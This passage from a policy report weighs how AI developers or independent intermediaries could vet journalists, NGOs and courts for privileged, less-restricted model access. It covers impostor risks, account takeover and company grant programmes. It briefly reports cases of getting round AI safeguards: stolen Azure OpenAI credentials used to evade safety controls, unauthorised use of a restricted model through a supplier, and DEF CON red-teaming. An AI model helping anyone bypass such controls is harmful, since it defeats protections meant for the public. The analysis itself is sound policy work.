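| Safe settings | Researchers work in a secure room or over a connection that blocks downloads | Exploit work happens on an isolated machine |
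| Safe data | The office removes names and unnecessary detail | The developer lifts only the refusals that block the work |
| Safe outputs | Staff check that results don't identify anyone | A reviewer checks exploit code before it leaves the machine |

The last rule needs the most care. A statistician who checks a table for identifiable people has no reason to care whether it embarrasses a minister. But an AI developer that checked a newspaper's outputs would also see the newspaper's conclusions about the developer. The reviewer should therefore work for someone other than the developer, and check only for harms that the developer and the newspaper both named in advance.

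The French committee that controls access to confidential statistics shows that careful vetting need not be rare or slow. Alliancy reports that the committee handles about 750 requests a year and covers 579 administrative sources. It has decades of practice, and because the state owns most of the data, it rarely has to overcome a company's resistance. It is now studying broader permissions with continuous checks on how researchers use the data, an approach that would also suit AI access.

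In 2022 a working group of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, proposed a similar specialist body for platform data. The group included academics and company representatives. Its draft code of conduct argued that European privacy law allows platforms to share data with researchers under suitable safeguards, and it set stricter safeguards for more sensitive data. An independent intermediary would review research proposals and check the datasets and documentation that platforms supplied. Those checks might have caught the users missing from Facebook's data. The EU instead left the decisions to national regulators, who may consult outside experts.

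### What makes an intermediary independent

Funding matters most when the intermediary displeases whoever pays for it. The foundations that funded Social Science One didn't depend on Facebook, but when the data didn't arrive, all they could do was stop funding the research, which would have hurt the researchers more than the company. An AI intermediary that depended on developers' donations would be in an even weaker position. A compulsory levy on developers would be better, provided that neither the developers nor a minister could cut it after an unwelcome decision.

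The same problem arises earlier, when the vetters are appointed. Facebook didn't pick Social Science One's researchers, but it did choose which academics to make the agreement with. A regulator doesn't depend on the company in this way, but governments usually appoint its leaders. Government appointments may be acceptable for research on TikTok but dangerous for the exiled reporter if her host government is friendly with the one she left. Several bodies, such as courts, universities and press councils, could each appoint some of the vetters for fixed terms, so that none controlled a majority.

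An intermediary must also be able to make the company deliver. Social Science One could only negotiate, whereas the regulator's request under Article 40 is binding. The Commission can fine a company that ignores it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. That threat has some effect, because X changed its plan after the fine, though this came more than two years after the duty began.

Requiring the intermediary to give reasons and allow appeals protects applicants from the intermediary itself. The Dutch team could learn from its rejection because the regulator listed the conditions its application had failed to meet, whereas many of X's applicants got no explanation they could contest. Vetted researchers can challenge a refusal in court, but those who apply to the Irish regulator must do so under Irish law, wherever they live. For a small group, a quick, free appeal to a separate panel would be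 more useful than a right to sue abroad.

No gatekeeper in this history passes all of these tests. Social Science One did well on funding and on choosing researchers freely, but it failed because it couldn't compel the platform to share data. The Irish regulator has that power but had approved no one by September 2026. With an intermediary, overseers are still hand-picked, but by people who have less reason to fear the applicant and who may still be slow, overcautious or open to political pressure. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, a policy paper, places Article 40 within the existing power relations between platforms and governments. Those relations now extend to the US, where Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published the confidential decision against X in January 2026 and called it censorship.

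Moving the choice of researchers from the company to an outside body still helps somewhat. A regulator that rejects a badly prepared application can approve a better one the next year, whereas Facebook had a lasting interest in stopping research on its advertisements. The change helps most when the outside body's interests differ from those of both the company and the government, and it helps little if the company can ignore the body's decision.

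No law like Article 40 covers most privileged AI access, so an intermediary would have to get its power from a contract. The developer could commit to a fixed number of places for several years, accept whoever the intermediary chose within agreed limits, and pay a penalty for late delivery. The intermediary could also hold the accounts and pass on requests without naming the user, which would make it harder for the developer to cut off one critic. With an open-weight model, the intermediary could run its own copy without anyone's permission. That would help the reporter read her leaked documents, but it wouldn't help the appeal court, which needs the developer's internal records and can order the developer to produce them.

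## Impostors, stolen accounts and the error rate of identity checks

An independent intermediary may have less reason than a developer to reject critics, but an impostor can fool either. Access can reach the wrong hands in three ways: an applicant may give a false identity, a genuine institution may apply under its own name and then misuse its access, or a hacker may take over an honest recipient's account or device. Identity checks are designed to stop only the first.

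### Spies posing as reporters and scholars

Spies already pose as the kinds of people an access scheme would favour. APT42, an Iranian hacking group, has used the names of *The Washington Post*, *The Economist*, *The Jerusalem Post* and various NGOs to win the trust of journalists, researchers and activists. Rozmann, Koksal and colleagues (2024), writing in *Uncharmed* for the Google-owned security company Mandiant, link the group to the intelligence arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. They saw no sign that it had broken into the organisations whose names it used. In 2022 and 2023 the group took documents from legal-services and NGO victims in the United States and Britain, sometimes after weeks of friendly correspondence. Experts had attributed over 30 attacks on activists and dissidents to APT42 since 2015, according to Paganini (2022) in *Iran-linked APT42 is behind over 30 espionage attacks*,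 though that count covers only attacks that someone noticed and could trace.

Kimsuky, a group under North Korea's military intelligence service, also uses impersonation to target experts on Korea. The FBI's *North Korea Using Social Engineering to Enable Hacking of Think Tanks* (2023), a joint advisory with other US and South Korean agencies, describes how its hackers pose as real journalists, professors and think-tank staff, sometimes after taking over the real person's email account. Gatekeepers who checked an application by replying to that account would get false confirmation from the impostor, so they should use contact details they found independently.

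More recent cases are more relevant to AI access. In 2025 ICIJ, a network of investigative reporters, published *China Targets*, an exposé of how Beijing threatens its critics. Someone then impersonated a reporter who had worked with the network, and ICIJ traced the attempt to a wider campaign against it and its partners. *Tall Tales* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, found that the hackers often used the same assumed identities with several targets. Gatekeepers could exploit this by warning each other about false applicants.

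Impostors also use the names of legislatures. In July and August 2025, a China-aligned group posed as the chair of the US congressional committee on competition with China, according to The Hacker News (2025). A year later, hackers posed as a former White House science official and then as a foreign-policy expert to approach AI specialists at universities, think tanks and law firms. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) reports that they offered a seat on a fake AI policy committee or a part in a fictitious Senate report. They also posed as an Anthropic employee, according to *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

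A real access scheme would give such hackers a more believable pretext, because newsrooms would expect emails about their applications. The gatekeeper therefore needs a reliable way to prove its identity to recipients, for example by handling all its business inside one portal and never asking for login details by email.

Democratic governments have also impersonated journalists. In 2007 an FBI agent posed as an Associated Press journalist to identify a teenager who had sent bomb threats to a school in Washington State. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2016 that the FBI's rules in 2007 hadn't forbidden it.

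These cases show that states will put a lot of work into a false identity. They provide little evidence of how often a vetting office would accept one, because most of the victims were individuals answering an email, who had no duty to check the sender and usually no procedure for doing so.

### Forged requests in the name of the police

Forged police requests are a closer comparison, because they deceived company staff whose job was to examine requests. When someone's life may be in danger, US law lets a technology company give user data to the police without a court order. Bloomberg News reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who forged such emergency requests in 2021. Discord, a chat service, confirmed that it had also answered a forged request. The hackers sent some of the forgeries from real police email accounts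 they had taken over.

Nobody has published a figure for how many forged requests succeeded, but companies have reported how often they complied with emergency requests in general. Apple provided data in response to 93% of those it received in the second half of 2020, and Meta to 77% in the first half of 2021. These high rates are defensible, because most requests were presumably genuine and refusing a genuine one could lead to a death. But they also mean that a forger who looked authentic had a good chance of getting data. The problem continued after it was publicized. In November 2024, the FBI warned companies that criminals were still sending false emergency requests from hacked government accounts.

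Courts easily pass a status test, and these forgeries exploited the same trust in official senders. A message from a real court's email system is good evidence that the court exists, but weak evidence that a judge wrote it. Privileged AI access is rarely a matter of life and death, so a gatekeeper has time to telephone the court's registry. If an applicant insists on an answer within the hour, the gatekeeper can offer a higher usage cap while it completes its checks.

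### Three experiments on screening

Case histories can't supply an error rate, because successful impostors mostly stay hidden. Researchers have estimated one by playing the impostor themselves.

*Global Shell Games* (2014), by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes the largest experiment. They tested firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require these firms to establish who the client really is, so that criminals can't hide behind an anonymous "shell" company. Posing as consultants, the researchers sent more than 7,400 email enquiries to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They varied the wording at random to compare how firms treated different kinds of customer.

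In 48% of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. Reminding firms of the international rules did not make them more careful, and offering to pay extra made them less careful. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. A likely reason is that the havens had been under international pressure for years to enforce the rules. A gatekeeper's reputation may therefore be a poor guide to how well it checks identities.

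The result probably overstates how often an AI gatekeeper would fail. The firms earned money from each client and lost little by asking no questions, whereas an incident involving a model that writes exploits could badly harm its developer. The experiment also measured only whether firms asked for documents at the enquiry stage, and some might have asked later. The comparison is closer for a paid tier, because the developer's sales staff have a reason to approve customers with few checks.

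The experiment also suggests that impostors could exploit schemes with several gatekeepers. If every firm that replied had an independent 48% chance of being lax, an impostor with three replies would have an 86% chance of finding at least one lax firm. Five competing intermediaries could help an honest applicant whom one had rejected unfairly, but they would also give an impostor five attempts. Gatekeepers could reduce this risk by sharing the names of applicants who used forged documents, but sharing every rejection would not be worth it, because one gatekeeper's prejudice against a critic would then spread to the others.

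James Pavur, a doctoral student at Oxford, ran a smaller test in 2019. European privacy law lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them, and Pavur sent such requests to about 150 organisations in his fiancée's name, with her consent. Of the 83 known to hold data about her, 24%, or about 20, sent it without checking who was asking. Another 16% asked for a kind of identification that would have been easy to forge. Pavur did not forge any, so the total share at risk is uncertain but could be as high as 40%. A further 39% asked for strong proof of identity, and most of the rest ignored the request or said they had no data.

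Privacy law pressed these organisations to answer within a month, with possible fines for ignoring a valid request. An AI gatekeeper is under no such pressure, so its rate of wrongful admissions should be lower and its rate of wrongful rejections higher. The percentages are also rough because Pavur used only one real person's name. His observation about size may apply to AI gatekeepers better than the rates do. Very large technology companies mostly handled the request well and small ones tended to ignore it, while medium-sized organisations that knew the law but had no specialist process made most of the mistakes. A new intermediary with a few staff and a lot of goodwill would closely resemble those medium-sized organisations.

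In a test that MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 DNA-synthesis firms shipped an order that proper screening should have stopped. The result is a warning for high-risk AI tiers, although the test covered the firms' checks on the product as well as on the customer.

The three experiments measured how often organisations neglected to check properly, and a gatekeeper can mostly fix neglect by asking every applicant for evidence and confirming it independently. They didn't measure how often a careful check fails against a skilled forger, which is what a developer would most want to know about its riskiest tier, and they don't show what share of applicants for AI access would be impostors. A scheme operator who assumes that its checks will stop 90% of impostors is expecting to do much better than most of the organisations in these tests, and should hire someone to test that assumption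 before opening the riskier tiers.

### Genuine credentials, bad faith

A suspected spy may have a real name and a real press card. Pablo González had reported for Spanish news outlets for years when Polish agents arrested him near the Ukrainian border in February 2022. Poland accused him of working for Russian military intelligence, which he denied. In August 2024 he went to Moscow in a prisoner exchange, and President Putin met the group at the airport. Whether or not the accusation was true, his long record of published journalism would have let him pass both a status test and a function test.

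Western intelligence services have recruited reporters as well. In 1976 a US Senate committee found that the CIA had maintained covert relationships with about 50 American journalists or employees of American media organisations. They were a tiny share of the profession, but the committee could count only the relationships that the CIA disclosed to it.

An honest institution can also unknowingly hire an impostor. In 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies under stolen identities. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes how the practice has since spread from information technology to those sectors. A newsroom or NGO that recruits remotely could make the same mistake, and the gatekeeper would see only a known recipient's request to add a colleague.

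There is no good estimate of how often genuine institutions act in bad faith, and better identity checks wouldn't make bad faith less common. Funding disclosure may expose some of the institutions that do, but otherwise the gatekeeper has to rely on limits and monitoring.

### Why the best candidates are the most attacked

Account takeover is the risk that falls most heavily on honest recipients. Infosecurity Magazine's *Middle East Hack-for-Hire Operation Traced to South Asian APT Group* reports that hackers tried to break into the accounts of two prominent Egyptian journalists in 2023 and 2024 and a Lebanese journalist in 2025. The hackers failed against the Egyptians but got into the Lebanese journalist's Apple account. The investigators said success against the Egyptians would have exposed their families, associates and sources.

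Commercial spyware can go further and take over a whole phone. Most of the forensic evidence comes from Citizen Lab, Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital-rights group. The best-documented cases involve Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. The 2025 case, in which WhatsApp gave the warnings, involved spyware from another company, Paragon.

| Case | What the investigators found |
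|---|---|
| Al Jazeera, 2020 | Spyware on 36 phones belonging to staff |
| Phones from a leaked list of possible targets, 2021 | 67 phones examined, of which 23 had infections and 14 had signs of an attempt |
| El Salvador, 2022 | Infections of 35 journalists and members of civil society |
| Catalonia, 2022 | Infections of 51 people, including politicians, lawyers and activists |
| Users in more than 20 countries, 2025 | WhatsApp warned about 90 people, including journalists, though forensic tests have confirmed only a few infections |

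None of these counts is a rate for journalists in general. Investigators examine the phones of people who already have a reason to worry, so we can't apply the leaked-list figure, where 55% of tested phones had traces of Pegasus, to an ordinary newsroom. The counts also miss victims whose phones were never tested and infections that left no trace. They do show that several members of one organisation can be victims at once. A rule that two colleagues must approve each risky request may not help in that case.

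The work that best qualifies people for privileged access also attracts these attacks. A function test favours a reporter with a long record of exposing officials, and those officials have the most to gain from reading her messages. In the Committee to Protect Journalists' article *Egyptian, Lebanese Journalists Targeted in Cyber Attacks*, a specialist at Access Now says that the choice of targets and the cost of the attacks suggest government involvement, although researchers couldn't confirm it. Google estimated in 2019 that only about one in a million of its users faced attacks by hackers for hire. The share would be far higher among recipients of privileged access, and their new accounts would give attackers another reason to target them.

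A gatekeeper that scored applicants by their chance of being hacked would therefore reject its best candidates first. It would do better to spend money protecting them. Google reported in the same year that text-message codes stopped 76% of the targeted attacks it studied on its accounts, prompts on the user's phone stopped 90%, and physical security keys stopped all of them. A developer could afford to send two keys to every recipient. APT42 has got past both codes and phone prompts, so a tier with real uplift should require a key.

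A security key protects the login but not a phone or laptop that spyware has already taken over. What a thief gains from a compromised device depends on the access tier. Someone who takes over the exiled reporter's computer gets little from her higher usage cap, but the leaked documents could identify her source. The extra misuse risk to the public is small, while the danger to the source is severe, though most of that danger would exist without any AI. She needs protection for her documents more than limits on what the model will do. A thief who compromised the spyware laboratory could request new exploits in its name, which is another reason to keep that work on an isolated machine.

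Official institutions are not much safer. The US federal judiciary confirmed in August 2025 that hackers had attacked its electronic case-filing system, which holds sealed documents. Between September 2024 and March 2026, hackers broke into at least 284 mailboxes belonging to officials in NATO countries and Ukraine, including Ukraine's anti-corruption prosecutors, according to *На Западе раскрыли последствия масштабной хакерской операции против НАТО* ("The West reveals the consequences of a large-scale hacking operation against NATO"), a summary of a Reuters report by the Russian outlet News.ru. A developer that required a security review from every NGO but not from courts and prosecutors would be assuming that official status means good security.

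### Unauthorised use of restricted AI models

The clearest public case involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could repair their software first. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The story relies on an unnamed person and documents Bloomberg saw. According to The Next Web, the group also gave a live demonstration.

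*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group got in partly through the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic confirmed to Agence France-Presse that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. It said it had no evidence that the access had reached beyond those systems. This confirms the investigation but not every detail of the story. The claim that the group carried out no cyberattacks is also less reliable than it sounds, since it may have come from the group itself.

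None of the 40 chosen companies appears to have leaked anything. The weak point was a supplier to the developer, so stricter vetting of recipients would not have helped. The group apparently used the model for two weeks before the story came out. A newsroom with a stolen account could be just as slow to notice, so the provider has a reason to keep login records on every tier.

Thieves have also used honest customers' accounts. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft alleged that a group had stolen customers' credentials for its Azure OpenAI service, evaded the safety controls and resold access to people who used it to make harmful images. The customers were ordinary businesses with no special reason to expect an attack, and their only mistake was failing to protect a password-like key.

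False accounts are a bigger problem where checks are light. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't offer in China, to train their own models. These accounts were for generally available models, so we can't use the figure to estimate how many impostors would pass a stricter check. But the case suggests that an impostor who mainly wants a large volume of exchanges has easier options than creating a fake newspaper to qualify for privileged access.

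David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access to Mythos, and that each addition made a leak more likely. He also said, without offering evidence, that China must already have broken in. His first point is sound, though the number of people with access matters more than the number of institutions. Fifty newsrooms and laboratories with three named users each would add 150 people to a group of thousands. They would attract more attacks per person than a typical Microsoft engineer, and most would have less protection, so they could add disproportionate risk. Even so, a developer that has already given thousands of corporate employees access to a model can't reasonably treat a few carefully protected outsiders as a wholly new kind of danger.

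## AI company programmes for newsrooms, nonprofits and courts, 2019 to 2026

AI companies were choosing outsiders for special access years before Mythos. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the smallest of four sizes at once and the others in May, August and November. In the meantime it gave larger versions to four research partners for non-commercial work: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute in California.

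Cornell tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. Middlebury trained the model further on extremist writing and showed that it could then produce propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI published the findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), alongside the final release of GPT-2, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The partners got early access to a model that had no trained refusals. Later company programmes have not given newsrooms and charities as much access. Nobody has reported a leak from the partners, but a leak would have mattered little because two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model in August 2019. They had built it with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

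### Access for researchers

As models became products, companies set up standing programmes for researchers. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), supported by the Mozilla Foundation, compared six developers using public documents and interviews. Four of the six, including OpenAI and Anthropic, let researchers apply for subsidised use of their models. Applicants described themselves and their project, then waited four to six weeks at OpenAI or about four at Anthropic. The companies said little about how they chose among applicants. Earlier work by Longpre and colleagues, cited in the study, found a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Asking what a researcher plans to do is a sensible check against misuse, but it also lets a company turn down research that might embarrass it.

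Companies also invited outsiders to test models before release, mostly on risks the companies already considered important. OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4 testers were mainly English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain. Anthropic commissioned tests from some civil-society groups, including the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism on radicalisation. Commissioned groups can find serious problems, but the company decides what they test.

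Researchers who tested models without an invitation could lose their accounts, because a test of a safeguard looks much like an attack on it. The image company Midjourney closed the accounts of people who were checking whether its model copied protected work, and gave no refunds. But four developers supplied versions of their models that wouldn't ban anyone for forbidden prompts to a public test at the 2023 DEF CON conference, where hackers tried to get past the models' safeguards. The participants worked on secured laptops and reported flaws through an agreed process.

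Some of the study's findings are now out of date. Harrington and Vermeulen reported that developers shared nothing about how people used their models, but Anthropic and OpenAI both published large studies of usage in 2025. Developers that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give enough independent evaluators free access, including to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate over the findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The promise of access has exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and it covers people who evaluate models, so a court or a newspaper couldn't use it to get help with its ordinary work.

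### Grants to newsrooms

The main programmes for newsrooms and community groups give money or credits, which are vouchers for a company's computing services.

| Programme | What it gives | Recipients | Who chooses them | Main published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project, 2023 | $5 million and up to $5 million in credits from OpenAI | 13 newsrooms by October 2024 | American Journalism Project | Nonprofit newsrooms it already supports |
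| American Journalism Project, July 2026 | $5 million over two years and $3 million in credits from OpenAI | More newsrooms from the same group | American Journalism Project | As before |
| Lenfest AI Collaborative, October 2024 | $2.5 million and $2.5 million in credits from each of OpenAI and Microsoft | 11 news organisations | Lenfest Institute, with two outside firms | An AI project, and a duty to share the results |
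| Lenfest AI Collaborative, September 2026 | $5 million and $5 million in credits from OpenAI | Not yet chosen | Lenfest Institute | No plan to use AI mainly to replace human reporting and writing |
| People-First AI Fund, 2025 | $50 million | 208 groups in the first wave, others later | OpenAI Foundation | US community groups, after an open call |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | 163 nonprofits | OpenAI Foundation | Community services, arts or local journalism |

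The American Journalism Project funds nonprofit local news in the United States. OpenAI's *Partnership with American Journalism Project to support local news* set out the original terms, and Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024) names some of the newsrooms that benefited, such as The Marshall Project, which covers criminal justice. According to American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026), the newsrooms it supports can now also use ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations. Much of the work has been on the business side. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) mentions fundraising and messages to donors, as well as data analysis and translation.

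The Lenfest programme pays for each newsroom to hire an AI engineer for two years. The institute ran the selection with help from FT Strategies, a media consultancy, and Nota, which sells AI tools to newsrooms (Lenfest Institute, 2025). It also owns *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, one of the first five recipients. There is no sign that this led to a bad choice, since the *Inquirer* built an archive search tool that two other newsrooms have adapted. But an applicant that lost to the *Inquirer* could reasonably ask for an independent review, and the institute doesn't mention one in its published account of the selection.

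The criteria favour newsrooms that are already strong. Lenfest described the five organisations it added in 2025 as operating "at significant scale". In Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’*, the *Standard*'s chief executive says it received $150,000 because it had the engineers to build new tools. The *Standard*'s main early funder was a billionaire investor. These criteria are sensible for a programme meant to produce software that others can reuse, but they would exclude an exiled reporter with no engineers and no American newsroom.

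OpenAI alone paid for the September 2026 expansion of the Lenfest AI fellowships. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, summarises a report by Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab. Lenfest will now consider local television stations and statewide public-service newsrooms, and expects no more than half of the 11 current participants to return. Microsoft hasn't decided whether to continue after its funding ends in 2027. As an example of what the credits buy, Abu-Fadel reports that the *Inquirer* processed more than 270,000 archive images at about 5 cents each, which comes to roughly $13,500.

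OpenAI has also funded one news company, Axios, directly. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) reports that OpenAI will pay for the newsrooms for three years, and that Axios called the undisclosed sum "significant". In return, OpenAI can use Axios content to answer its users' questions, according to Engadget's *Axios partners with OpenAI, forgetting the scorpion stung the frog*. The Lenfest programme does not give OpenAI this kind of access to participating newsrooms' archives.

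The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has given away more than either journalism programme. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes the fund's first round, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the second, in which the average grant was about $307,000. Recipients can spend the money as they like and need not use OpenAI's products, or any AI, which leaves them much freer than credits do. One recipient, the American Journalism Project, now receives money from both the company and the foundation.

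### Discounts for nonprofits and one-dollar offers to government

A nonprofit that doesn't win a grant can still get a discount. In May 2024, OpenAI began offering nonprofits 20% off its plan for small teams and 50% off its plan for large organisations. Anthropic began offering them up to 75% off its equivalent plans in December 2025.

Both companies leave the checking to outside validators such as Goodstack, a British firm that verifies nonprofits for many technology companies. Goodstack checks applicants against official registers and confirms that the person applying represents the organisation. This is good enough for a discount, because an impostor who passes gains only a lower bill, but it has the weaknesses of any check that relies on government registers.

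Governments got much larger discounts. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to every agency in the US executive branch for $1 each for a year. Six days later Anthropic offered Claude at the same price to all three branches, including Congress and the federal courts. Google then undercut both by offering its product for 47 cents per agency. These prices were far below cost, and the companies presumably hoped that agencies would keep paying after the offers ended.

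Anthropic's offer is the clearest example of an AI company equipping courts. When Anthropic made the offer, it was the defendant in a federal copyright suit brought by book authors, which it soon agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. No evidence suggests that the offer was meant to influence that suit, and a price open to every court is hard to use as a reward for one judge. A more practical problem is that judges using the product in such a suit would be typing their questions into a system made by one of the parties.

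The courts also depended on the executive branch, because the offer ran through its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA). In February 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The GSA ended its deal with Anthropic, and a senior official there said this applied to all three branches of government. A federal judge suspended the president's order in March. A court that wants an AI system should sign its own contract, even at a higher price.

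### Cheaper access, with the usual refusals

The programmes described here give newsrooms, nonprofits, legislatures and courts money, credits or cheaper versions of products that any business can buy. None gives them a model with fewer refusals. Enterprise plans have advantages, including higher usage limits and a promise not to train on the customer's data by default, but a paying law firm gets those too.

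Some outsiders have had more access. Since late 2023, according to Harrington and Vermeulen, members of OpenAI's network of outside testers have occasionally used "base models", which lack some of the usual safety training. Developers have also opened access tiers for vetted cybersecurity and biology users. These users qualify by technical field, so a laboratory that investigates spyware might be admitted as a security team, but not solely for its record of exposing abuses.

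The newsroom and nonprofit programmes add very little misuse risk, because participants get models with the same restrictions as everyone else's. An impostor who fooled Lenfest would gain an engineer's salary and some credits for using such a model. For the same reason, the programmes show almost nothing about how safely a newsroom would handle a less restricted model.

### Whether the money buys influence

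A company can gain influence over a newsroom without making any demands. If OpenAI pays for a newspaper's only AI engineer, the editor may hesitate to run a story that could annoy OpenAI. OpenAI and Microsoft have committed $20 million in cash and credits to the Lenfest programme. OpenAI has now promised $15 million of that, so the newsrooms would struggle to replace its support if it left.

Ben Werdmuller, who ran technology at the investigative newsroom ProPublica while it was in the programme, gives a reassuring account. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026) recalls that ProPublica didn't have to use any particular vendor and that nobody asked for anything that would compromise the newsroom's trust or safety. He had left ProPublica when he wrote this, which made it easier to complain, and he describes himself as "very far from being an AI fanboy".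 But he had overseen technology, so he might not have known if an editor had quietly dropped a story. ProPublica is also unusually well protected, because it chose its own fellows and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid part of their cost, according to ProPublica.

Researchers have studied Google's funding of news for longer. In *Google, the media patron*, Fanta and Dachwitz (2020) analysed who received money from Google's €150 million innovation fund for European news and interviewed managers and journalists in Germany. Most of the money went to established commercial publishers in western Europe. The interviewees reported no direct interference by Google, but Fanta and Dachwitz warned that recipients might censor themselves. Interviews are a weak way to detect self-censorship, because journalists may not notice it and have good reason not to admit it.

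Papaevangelou (2023), in *Funding Intermediaries*, mapped grants from Google and Facebook and argued that both companies often worked through journalism organisations, which made the money seem more legitimate and spread the companies' influence. The argument would also apply to Lenfest and the American Journalism Project, since both need OpenAI to renew its grants and may avoid applicants likely to cause trouble. Like Fanta and Dachwitz, Papaevangelou traced money and relationships but didn't measure whether coverage changed.

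The best measurement of how a company's money affects news coverage of it comes from advertising. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) examined how American newspapers covered car safety recalls. Papers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Recalls are a good test because readers want to know about dangerous cars, while manufacturers want less coverage. Car advertising was a far larger share of newspapers' income than AI credits are, so the credits probably have a smaller effect, but the study makes it hard to believe that the effect is always zero.

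Think tanks face the same pressure. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who studied monopolies at the New America Foundation, praised the European Union for fining Google. Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family foundation had given New America more than $21 million. Within days, New America's president told Lynn that his team would have to leave. She denied that Google had asked for this and said the problem was how Lynn had dealt with his colleagues. Her account may be true, but other researchers there would have noticed the timing.

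Journalists can also get money from outside the AI companies. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network* has supported 35 fellows in 29 countries, each reporting for ten months on how governments and companies use AI. After one report it supported, Meta removed 14 Instagram profiles carrying AI-made images of child sexual abuse. A group of foundations will give the Pulitzer Center $500,000, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism will make grants to newsrooms by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). Tarbell is close to the AI safety movement, which has its own views about how journalists should cover AI, so a newsroom would be safest with several funders who disagree.

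The companies' programmes offer only cheaper ordinary access, so outside money could replace nearly all of what they give. Tarbell's fund alone equals the cash and credits that OpenAI has just promised Lenfest. A newsroom with a foundation grant can buy the same model at the normal price, without any obligation to the developer. But if the newsroom needs something that isn't for sale, such as a model that will rebuild a piece of spyware, no foundation can supply it without the developer's consent. A tier with fewer refusals would therefore make newsrooms more dependent on the developer than any of the companies' grants do.

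### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI came into open conflict with groups it might one day have to vet. Elon Musk, one of its founders, had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional company, and several nonprofits also opposed the change. In the second half of the year OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven of them, including the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, and two much smaller groups, Encode and The Midas Project.

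OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating his supposedly independent allies. That is a legitimate question in a lawsuit, and a party can normally demand relevant documents from outsiders. Kwon pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case. Musk had also given money to the Future of Life Institute.

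The demands went well beyond Musk. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had asked for his private messages about a California AI safety bill that Encode had supported. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked his group to name every journalist, congressional office and former OpenAI employee it had spoken to about the restructuring. Both groups denied that Musk funded them. Johnston said insurers then refused to cover his group because of the dispute. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

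No public report suggests that OpenAI closed the groups' ChatGPT accounts or raised their prices. That same autumn, it was taking applications for the first People-First AI Fund. A large company can be generous to hundreds of community groups while fighting the few that oppose it, so the number of grants is weak evidence of how it would treat a critic.

The subpoenas also make it harder to vet groups by asking who funds them. A careful gatekeeper would ask Encode or The Midas Project this before giving either a less restricted model, but OpenAI had demanded much the same information as their opponent in a legal dispute. Such a group could hardly trust the company's access team with a list of its donors, and would need an intermediary barred by contract from passing the list on.

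## Abuse logs against source confidentiality and legal privilege

An independent intermediary can keep a group's donor list from an AI developer, but hiding the group's questions is much harder because the developer's computers have to process them to answer them. Developers' abuse logs of recent conversations help them catch thieves and impostors, but the logs also contain whatever reporters have typed about their sources or lawyers about their clients. A court or a government may later demand these logs.

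### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

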